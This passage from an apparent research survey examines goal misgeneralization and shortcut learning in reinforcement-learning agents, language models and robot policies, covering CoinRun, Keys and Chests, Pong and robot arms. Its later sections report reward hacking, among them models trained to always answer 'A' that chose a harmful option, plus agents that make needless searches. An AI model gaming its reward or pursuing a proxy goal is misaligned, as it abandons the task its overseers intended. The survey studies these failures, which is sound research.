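In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for a few tens of episodes recovered most of the lost reward and identified the right variables. A competing method, which trains the learner to produce behaviour that looks like the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper. In the games, running the policies did as well as networks without the extra symbol on Pong and UpNDown, and improved the result on Enduro. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the games, probably because agreement with an expert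 is an imperfect guide to reward.

The usual remedy is DAgger. It lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach a similar reward. Both approaches use information the recordings lack, either rewards or new answers from the expert. Similarly, image researchers working with Colored MNIST could not tell from held-out training images which network used the digit.

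### Is causal confusion about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner can observe every relevant variable, so no hidden common cause distorts the data. Behavioural cloning would succeed given unlimited recordings that cover all situations and a network able to represent the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the training and test data, which feedback makes worse. A learner that brakes by mistake sees "brake" as its previous action, brakes again, and moves further from anything in the recordings.

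Two known bounds describe the effect. A learner that makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps will take about Tε wrong steps in total if it can recover from each error. If one error can ruin all later steps, the total may be as high as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is one wrong step in the first case and as many as 100 in the second.

The objection seems right for these experiments, since more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap. This makes the copycat problem more like Waterbirds than Colored MNIST, because the intended variables are the better predictor but counterexamples are too rare to make the learner use those variables. A version with a hidden variable, such as something only the expert can see, would be closer to Colored MNIST, because more demonstrations would not help.

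Recent work on robots also points to missing data. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to enter a fixed seven-digit password, which requires remembering how many buttons they have pressed. Extra training to predict this number made one version more accurate on recordings of the expert, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. Good performance on the recordings was therefore no evidence that the network would still count correctly after making mistakes. Training the network to predict 50 future actions instead of 10 made it more robust but did not solve the problem.

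Removing a suspicious input may also just lead the learner to use another shortcut. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through forests. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. Replacing its last command with one from another frame changed its output by 0.85 metres per second, whereas replacing the camera image or the destination changed it by only 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the network relied on the measured speed instead. DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1%, but further rounds and variants did not improve on this, and the drone still copied its last command on expert frames.

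### Lost competence is not a proxy goal

None of these experiments by itself shows an agent pursuing a proxy goal. The drone crashes, the copying driver keeps accelerating, and the Key2Door agent pushes against a door it cannot open, all of which are failures of skill or bad habits. The T-Maze agent comes closest, since it walks competently to the wrong goal, but a fixed link between location and action explains this just as well. Distinguishing a habit from a goal takes further tests. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that causal confusion can also lead to a wrong goal, although research has mostly treated it as a reason agents fail to learn goal-directed behaviour at all.

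A larger experiment shows how heavily skill can depend on familiar situations. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained agents to make simulated robots walk, then had each agent take over partway through another agent's successful run. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests but 81.6% of the time after taking over from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell when it started from another agent's. With a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, PPO agents failed only about 3.5% of the time after a takeover.

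A test level may likewise put an agent in states it no longer visits, and a failure there may not be evidence about its goal. The experimenter can use the relay test to control for this by starting the agent in the same unfamiliar state on a level where both goals require the same actions. If the agent fails there too, it has lost the skill.

### The share the designer sets and the share the agent experiences

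Reward depends only on what the agent did, so in a level with the coin behind the start, the agent must turn back to learn that turning back is rewarded. In the eleven-cell corridor, suppose the designer puts the coin two steps behind the agent in 1% of the levels, and the agent moves left with a probability of 5% at each step. The agent then walks straight to the coin in only one of 400 of these counterexamples, or one of 40,000 episodes overall. In the other counterexamples, it learns at most that running right earned no reward.

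The experienced share can also change while the environment stays the same. In Key2Door, visits to location 6 without the key fall from 16.8% to almost none as the policy improves. Methods that select levels can instead raise the share. In most settings of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the learner played distinguishing levels more often under these methods than the designer's generator produced them.

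An experimenter should therefore report both the designed share and the experienced share. The level generator determines the designed share. To measure the experienced share, the experimenter can log how often the agent reaches states where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions, and how often it takes the action that the intended goal requires. If the algorithm uses a replay buffer, the experimenter should measure the share in the samples drawn for training, which may differ from the agent's latest behaviour.

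Because the correlation can strengthen during training, experiments need to test copies of the agent saved along the way as well as the final one. The T-Maze agent would have looked robust after 10,000 steps and failed after 100,000, although its training return showed no sign of the change. Tests of saved copies show when a proxy goal appeared and whether the agent never learned the intended rule or learned it and then lost it. An agent that never learned the rule needs more or clearer counterexamples. One that lost it has already had useful experiences, and a larger replay buffer or continued exploration may be enough to preserve what it learned.

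## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour over time?

When a classifier labels an image whose features conflict, its answer shows which feature it followed. An agent in a test level produces a path of perhaps a hundred actions, from which the experimenter has to infer what goal, if any, it was pursuing. One path is seldom enough, because several goals may explain it equally well or the agent may have reached a target by accident. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had mostly been running into displaced coins by chance. An agent that misses its target may have been pursuing another one, or it may lack the skill to get there.

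### Several rewards can explain one path

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. There is usually more than one such reward, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the reasons into two classes.

Representational unidentifiability remains no matter how long the agent is observed. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does not change which policy is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no observation can rule out that the agent has no preferences.

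Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments observed so far. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The observer has to move the walls to find out. In one rebuilt maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, it shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

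The same ambiguity arises when a program learns a reward from someone's choices. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that watches Alice book two flights. In one case, she chooses a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her other choice follows the same pattern. Alice dislikes stops, high prices and night flights, but her choices also fit someone who dislikes stops and enjoys expensive night flights. An assistant that infers the second set of preferences books the worst flight for Alice from the next list.

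An experimenter who can decide where every action leads needs only a few environments to remove experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, it takes seven rounds to find the best state and seven more to find the worst. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best or worst one. Adjusting the odds over another seven rounds determines every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the whole procedure uses 21 environments. In other simulations, the experimenter could only place walls in a grid of 100 squares, and the largest reward was 10. Even the best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5.

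The procedure assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which makes it difficult to apply to trained networks. Each new maze can help distinguish between more goals, but the agent may not be able to act competently in an unfamiliar maze. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability because the agent first encounters situations that distinguish the two goals at test time. They still needed a way to tell whether an agent was pursuing the wrong goal or no goal at all.

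### The agents-and-devices test

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) asks when it is useful to describe a system by a goal. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. At the other extreme is the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

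The test turns this comparison into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps observations to actions, and an agent is something that roughly maximizes a reward. For a trajectory τ, meaning a record of what the system observed and did, the two mixtures are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

The first sum runs over possible rewards R and the second over possible devices d. The weights η are prior probabilities, set before seeing the trajectory. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

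P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy's goal as having misgeneralized if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The same calculation ranks candidate goals, since the probability of a reward R given the trajectory is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

Consider an agent that runs right from cell 2 to cell 10 of the eleven-cell corridor. Suppose its goal is equally likely to be any of the 11 cells, and it takes the best action with probability 1 − ε, where every ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the goal is cell 10, all eight moves were best, and the probability of this, averaged over ε, is 1/9. Multiplying by the prior of 1/11 gives 0.0101, and the other possible goals raise the total to 0.0110. Compare this with a device whose moves depend only on the cell ahead and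 its own last move, which is set to "right" at the start. This device is in the same situation at all eight steps. If all ways of dividing its probability among left, right and staying put are equally likely, eight moves to the right have a probability of 2/90, or 0.0222. If the agent and the device were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the runner is an agent is now 0.33. The rule "keep going right while the way is free" explains the run better than a goal does, so evidence for a goal has to come from turns or stops that such a rule would not produce.

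Langosco and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of trajectory in a 20-by-20 grid world. In the table, a lower value of −log p means the mixture fits the trajectory better.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
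| Random moves, unless it meets a memorized route and follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly classifies the random mover as incompetent and both walkers as competent. The walker with the wrong goal and the one with the right goal differ only in their reward.

This was an easy trial because the researchers generated the trajectories with a script instead of training networks, and their list of possible goals contained every accessible square. Their devices also received only the type of cell ahead as input, not their own position, so they could hardly have headed for a particular square. A device that received its coordinates could store one action for each square and exactly reproduce the behaviour of the walker with the wrong goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the observer. They note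 that if every computer program counts as a possible device, some devices contain a complete planner, and the agent explanation can then beat the device explanation by at most a fixed factor.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices restrictive, since a system of several agents doesn't fit it naturally. For CoinRun and the cheese maze, they judged the agents' goals by where the agents went.

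### When the proxy is a step towards the goal

In CoinRun, running right and getting the coin merely coincide. In Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, a maze where only opening chests earns reward, the proxy of collecting keys is a necessary step towards the intended goal, because each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

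During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it didn't need half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the game, and left a chest unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

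How much return an agent loses by fetching a key it doesn't need depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor holding one key, with a chest 10 steps to its right and another key 5 steps to its left. One version of the level has a second chest just beyond the first. Each chest gives a reward of 1. The table compares the returns from fetching the other key first and from going to the nearest chest first.

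| Level | Order | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chests | Key first | 1.961 | 1.644 |
| Two chests | Chest first | 1.952 | 1.582 |
| One chest | Key first | 0.981 | 0.826 |
| One chest | Chest first | 0.991 | 0.914 |

Fetching the other key first saves the agent a long walk back if there are two chests, because it will need both keys. If there is only one chest, the other key is useless and the detour only delays the reward. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of ten steps reduces the value of a chest's reward by only 1%, and one of about 690 steps halves it. Without discounting, a detour doesn't reduce the reward unless time runs out.

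A short detour for a spare key is weak evidence that the agent prefers keys to chests, because an agent that cares only about chests loses almost nothing by making the detour. The episodes where the agent chased the keys shown in its inventory are stronger evidence because it gave up a whole chest, though it also seems to have mistaken the displayed keys for real ones. Ending the episode in the one-chest level after 15 steps would make the choice clearer, because an agent that fetched the key first would earn nothing.

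### What the critic values

The agents in these experiments were trained with PPO, which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic estimates the expected return from the current observation. The critic's estimates might seem a more direct guide to the agent's goal than the path the agent takes.

Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall, which was always next to the coin in training.

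If the policy had the same target as the critic, it should stop at the wall. The researchers tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time, even though the critic's estimate in a typical run peaked just before the wall. This is the main evidence that the policy's proxy was "move right" and not "go to the wall".

The mismatch is understandable, because PPO uses the critic to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, and the finished policy acts without it. Nothing lay beyond the wall in training, so neither part had learned how to handle that area. Still, the result shows that a critic's estimates are an unreliable measure of a policy's goal, even when the two share image-processing layers, as they did in these agents. An experimenter who inspects the critic should confirm any conclusion by watching what the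 policy does.

### When only the episode gets longer

Experimenters usually separate two goals by moving an object or changing its colour. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues only let the episode run longer. The world is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. An apple earns the agent 1 point, and a collision with a monster loses the agent 1 point unless it carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

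Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely learned what to do without them. At test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

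Single-image tests have no counterpart to this shift. The rules and starting positions come from the same distribution in training and at test, and the agent creates the unfamiliar situation itself by playing well. The agent's behaviour also determines what it observes in policy confounding, but there the data change over the course of training, while here the situation changes within one episode. A designer who tested the agent on any number of new 25-step episodes would find nothing wrong.

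More than two goals fit the short episodes. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a blog post about these experiments, lists "collect shields and apples", "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples" and "collect exactly five shields, then apples". The agent's behaviour at test looks most like the first. The post suggests that training favours simple goals, but gives no experimental evidence for this. Shah and colleagues place the agent between the extremes because it collected somewhat fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

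The long episode changes the number of monsters, but the agent may also end up with more shields than it ever held in training. Starting some short episodes with no monsters and the agent holding no shields would show whether the absence of monsters alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

Poor skill can also hide the difference between two goals. In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops and learns continuously, without separate episodes. New trees appear faster when more are standing. With one tree left, the next takes about 12 steps on average, but with none left it takes about a million. At first the agent was so clumsy that "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required it to get better at chopping, so watching it for longer at this stage would not have shown which goal it had. Once it had improved, it cut down every tree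 in most copies of the world, then went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing.

### A shortcut policy or a shortcut goal?

An agent can also pursue the right goal using the wrong cue. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching either of them.

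The researchers noticed this because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read. The agents receive a list of objects and their relations instead of pixels, and a decision tree chooses the action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue. When the researchers hid the opponent, both these agents and ordinary pixel-based agents dropped to the level of random play. Maps of which pixels influenced the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they had not revealed the problem.

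Hiding the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, which might explain part of the drop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) kept the opponent visible but made it stand still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Algorithm | Normal opponent | Opponent that stands still |
|---|---|---|
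| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six algorithms produced agents that lost heavily. IMPALA's score hardly changed, so the shortcut is not inevitable, although its agents were also weaker than most against the normal opponent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the shortcut by deleting the opponent from the agent's list of objects. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the hidden opponent. Watching the ball therefore worked as well as watching the paddle in ordinary Pong, so the training reward did not favour it.

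Blüml and colleagues chose changes that make a game easier, because an agent's failure in a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. They also tested about 130 people on 15 changed games, and people's scores rose on 13 of them, including Pong. Part of this gain may come from practice, since everyone played the changed version last, but the higher scores still make it unlikely that the changes made these games harder.

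Testing an agent in an easier version of a game still doesn't show which goal it has. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars so that the chicken could walk across, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 and the C51 agent's from 32 to 0. The agents could no longer cross the road, and staying on the near side serves no obvious goal.

Blüml and colleagues' phrase "the right actions for the wrong reasons" seems to fit the Pong failure better than Delfosse and colleagues' description of it as goal misalignment, with the agent optimizing a "side-goal". The agent has learned a shortcut policy, which chooses actions by a cue that indicates the right action only under training conditions. When the cue fails, the agent misses the ball. An agent with a shortcut goal instead competently reaches something else, like the mouse that crosses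 an unfamiliar maze to the corner and ignores the cheese.

The Pong agent might still have a goal of its own, such as keeping its paddle level with the opponent's. The scores can't provide evidence of this, but a recording of both paddles could. If the agent's paddle settled at the height of the opponent's motionless paddle while the ball flew past, its behaviour would be consistent with that goal in Shah and colleagues' sense. If it wandered, the agent would merely have lost its skill. Even if the paddles lined up perfectly, we couldn't tell whether the agent had a goal or was only reacting, as with Orseau and colleagues' thermostat, because "move towards the opponent's height" is equally simple as a goal and as a reaction.

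### The case for and against the word "goal"

The argument for using the word "goal" is that it helps people predict behaviour. Someone who knows that the mouse heads for the top right corner can predict its turns in thousands of mazes, and no short list of reactions would predict them as well. Shah and colleagues use the word in this sense, without assuming that the network represents a goal.

However, the word "goal" can mislead by suggesting a fixed aim that the agent carries from one situation to the next. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't support this, since it ties a goal to a particular setting, and one policy can be consistent with several goals in training but only some of them at test. The passable wall is also evidence against a single aim inside the CoinRun agent, whose two parts had learned different proxies. No goal is needed to explain a policy that repeats one action,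 as the run along the corridor showed.

The word "goal" is most useful when an agent reaches the same end by different actions. By this standard, the mouse has a shortcut goal, because the route to the corner differs in every maze. The Pong agent has a shortcut policy. The CoinRun agent is in between, because it needs skill to jump over obstacles that differ from level to level but always travels in the same direction.

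An experimenter can test such a case by changing which actions lead to the proxy. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* points out that "go to the end of the level" and "always travel to the right" might produce different behaviour if the agent did not start at the left edge. In a mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end wall on the left, an agent that seeks the end should go left, while one with a habit of moving right would push against the right edge. The experimenter would also need an agent trained on levels that run in both directions, to rule out the possibility that the mirrored picture is too unfamiliar.

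## Does the design work for language-model agents and robots?

The maze agents started from random weights, so any goal they had came from the experiment. Researchers have since applied the same design to language models and robot controllers, most of which had already trained on huge amounts of text or images. Language models also write out their reasoning, so an experimenter can check whether a model worked out the right answer before giving a wrong one.

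### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset into four-option multiple-choice questions. They made two versions of the same 1,266 training questions. The correct option was always A in the biased version and in a random position in the unbiased version. The test used 135 new questions with the correct option in a random position.

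The models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. A model earned reward for choosing the correct letter and following the required format, but its reasoning did not affect the reward. In biased training, "always choose A" therefore earned as much as solving the problem, just as running right earns as much as getting the coin in CoinRun.

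Mishra and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. After biased training, many of the smaller ones chose A more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Unbiased | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Biased | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Unbiased | 82% | 26% |
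| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Biased | 31% | 94% |

If the correct answer is at A in a quarter of cases, a model that always chooses A scores 25%. Llama chose another letter in 6% of cases, so it could score at most about 31%. It did score about 31%, so it must nearly always have been right when it chose another letter.

This suggests that biased training had not destroyed the model's arithmetic. For more direct evidence, Mishra and colleagues counted the answers in which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. They checked the reasoning by comparing its final number with the correct one and, separately, by having a second language model judge whether it supported the correct solution. The table gives these cases as a share of all test answers.

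| Model | Number check, unbiased training | Number check, biased training | Judge, unbiased training | Judge, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

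In one case, the 3-billion model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but it chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2. The two checks give very different rates of such cases, especially for this model. After unbiased training, the judge found many more of them than the number check did, so the judge may overcount them. But both checks show a large increase in such cases in the models that took up the shortcut and still reasoned well.

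The order of training may have contributed to this split. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, the letter and then the reasoning in the second, and the reasoning and then the letter in the third. A model could therefore have learned to choose A before its reasoning could influence the choice. Training a model on the final format alone would show how much the order matters.

The larger Qwen models stayed highly accurate and rarely defaulted to A. GRPO may explain part of their resistance. If a model already answers a question correctly every time, all its sampled answers earn the same reward, so training on that question doesn't push it towards any letter. But size and skill alone don't predict which models resist, since the Llama model with 8 billion parameters adopted the shortcut even though it could reach 82% accuracy with unbiased training.

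The habit also carried over to other questions. On 50 exam questions in subjects such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time after biased training and 27% after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between making money by killing people and by honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. So the model had learned to prefer a position, and its answers to this one prompt are not evidence that its values had changed.

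To undo the shortcut, Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for another 200 steps on the unbiased questions. Some models then chose A about as often as models given only unbiased training. Others did not, and recovery on arithmetic did not guarantee recovery elsewhere. Two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions, and on the career question this model still chose the harmful option A in 70% of samples. After repairing a shortcut, designers should therefore repeat the test on questions unlike those used for the repair.

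The study shows that skill and choice can diverge within one answer. But it examines only one choice, and always giving the same letter is only a fixed response.

### A tag that sets off a needless search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied how an agent chooses a tool before giving its final answer. The agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 harder maths problems, for which Python is more useful. They added a tag to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. One tag looked like a reference to a web index, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third was an instruction on how to format the answer.

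During testing, the agent received each maths question twice, once with the tag and once without. Nothing else differed, so any extra searches were due to the tag. The table also includes results on GSM8K, which was not in the training data.

| Tag | Maths test | Search rate with / without tag | Accuracy with / without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Web index | Harder problems | 22.6% / 2.7% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
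| "Reference" | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| "Reference" | Harder problems | 9.5% / 1.8% | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
| Answer format | Harder problems | 23.4% / 1.7% | 48.8% / 57.4% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. An agent trained on the same questions without tags searched at most 1.8 points more often when a tag appeared at test, so the tag had little effect unless training had linked it to searching.

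In the first row, the agent searched far more often with the tag, but its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. An agent can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. If T stands for the agent's choice of tool, its chance of a correct answer to question x is

P(correct | x) = Σ_T π(T | x) · P(correct | x, T).

If the agent solves 85% of a set of problems whether or not it searches, its accuracy will be 85% even if it searches every time. Worst-group accuracy would miss the shortcut too, because it also counts only final answers. With the answer-format tag, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 12 points, but no one could tell from the score alone that the agent had also begun to search needlessly.

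The same training had no clear effect on the agent's use of Python. Yang and colleagues put tags that resembled code on the maths problems and then tested the agent on tagged factual questions. Needless use of Python rose by at most about 5 points, and it rose about as much in an agent trained without tags. They think a tag could trigger a tool only once the agent had learned to use that tool well. In training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

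Swapping the tags tested whether their wording also mattered. Code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. Search-like tags on the maths problems had no clear effect on the use of Python. So a strong shortcut appeared only when the agent had learned to use the tool and the tag resembled it. The evidence that competence matters is weaker than the evidence that wording matters, because it comes from comparing two tools that also differ in other ways. The obvious missing test is one with an agent that has learned to use Python well.

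Yang and colleagues removed the effect by changing the reward. GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each one that wasn't:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls.

With this reward, the agent almost never searched on maths questions, with or without a tag, and its accuracy did not fall. The results cover only maths, so it is unclear whether the agent also stopped searching for some facts it needed.

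With no counterexamples in training, the answer-format tag raised needless searches on the harder problems by 21.7 points. When 20% of the tagged training questions were maths problems, which served as counterexamples, the increase was still 11.7 points. At 30%, it disappeared. The counterexamples probably had a weak effect at 20% because the agent was penalized little for searching needlessly on them. If a needless search does not change the answer, the question resembles a non-distinguishing level. This doesn't explain the sudden change at 30%, which may be partly chance because each condition had only one training run.

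The shortcut affected one decision within a longer episode. The agent was still trying to answer the question, so this was a shortcut policy and not a proxy goal.

### A camera angle that decides the task

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. These networks learn by imitating demonstrations, and many train on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes from many separately recorded datasets. Each dataset usually has its own scenery, camera positions and tasks, so a network can often tell from the picture alone which task to perform. In a simulator, the researchers told three such networks to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently tried to pick up a coke can, a task from a different dataset.

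Xing and colleagues calculated how strongly the picture predicts the task in a simplified case. Two equally large datasets share no tasks and no viewpoints, but within each one every task appears equally often from every viewpoint. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the correlation is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within both datasets, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every term is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset an image comes from, but it no longer determines the exact task.

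The researchers then tested π₀, a network pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real arm. In 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, the arm put a bag of tissues on a plate. In 20 filmed by the right camera, it put a bag of snacks there. Both bags were always on the table. At test, they swapped the cameras, so each instruction came with the viewpoint that had been paired with the other bag in the demonstrations.

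People watched the recordings and gave each trial a shortcut score: 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong object, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The table gives the average scores.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag from one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
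| The same, plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object's demonstrations never showed either bag from the other camera, yet the robot apparently learned from one object that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task and applied this to the others. A designer may not need a counterexample for every combination, then. But each condition had only ten trials, and the third object also added training data, so part of the improvement may have a different cause.

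In a second experiment on the real arm, the background also differed. The robot learned to handle a banana on a yellow tablecloth in front of the left camera and a watermelon on a bare table in front of the right one. When the instruction named the fruit from the other setting, the shortcut score was 0.8. It fell to 0.25 after the researchers digitally swapped the fruits in the training images. Because the camera and the tablecloth changed together, the result doesn't show which of them the robot relied on.

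More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulation with ten tasks, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own. Each viewpoint then identified a single task, and MiniVLA, one of the networks they tested, failed completely on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

Picking up the wrong bag looks more like pursuing a proxy goal than choosing the letter A does, because the robot makes many movements to reach an object. But the robot may have chosen between two practised tasks at the start and then carried one out. The shortcut score also counts attempts to reach the wrong object even when they fail, so it doesn't measure competence. Moving the wrong bag while the robot reaches for it would test whether the robot adapts its movements to get the bag.

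### Goals pursued over many steps

A full counterpart to CoinRun would train a language model with a correct reward that two goals satisfy equally well. At test time, the model would have to pursue the wrong goal through a series of varied actions. Several experiments from 2026 have some but not all of these elements.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers prompted language models to maximize profit while running a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted from it when given a record of a weaker model doing so. The experiment tests how well a model keeps a goal over a long task, but not which goal a model learns from an ambiguous reward, because the goal came from the prompt.

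*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in small grid worlds. But the reward was deliberately incomplete, and a hidden score measured what the designer wanted, so the failures it found are examples of reward misspecification, like the boat that circled the lagoon, rather than goal misgeneralization.

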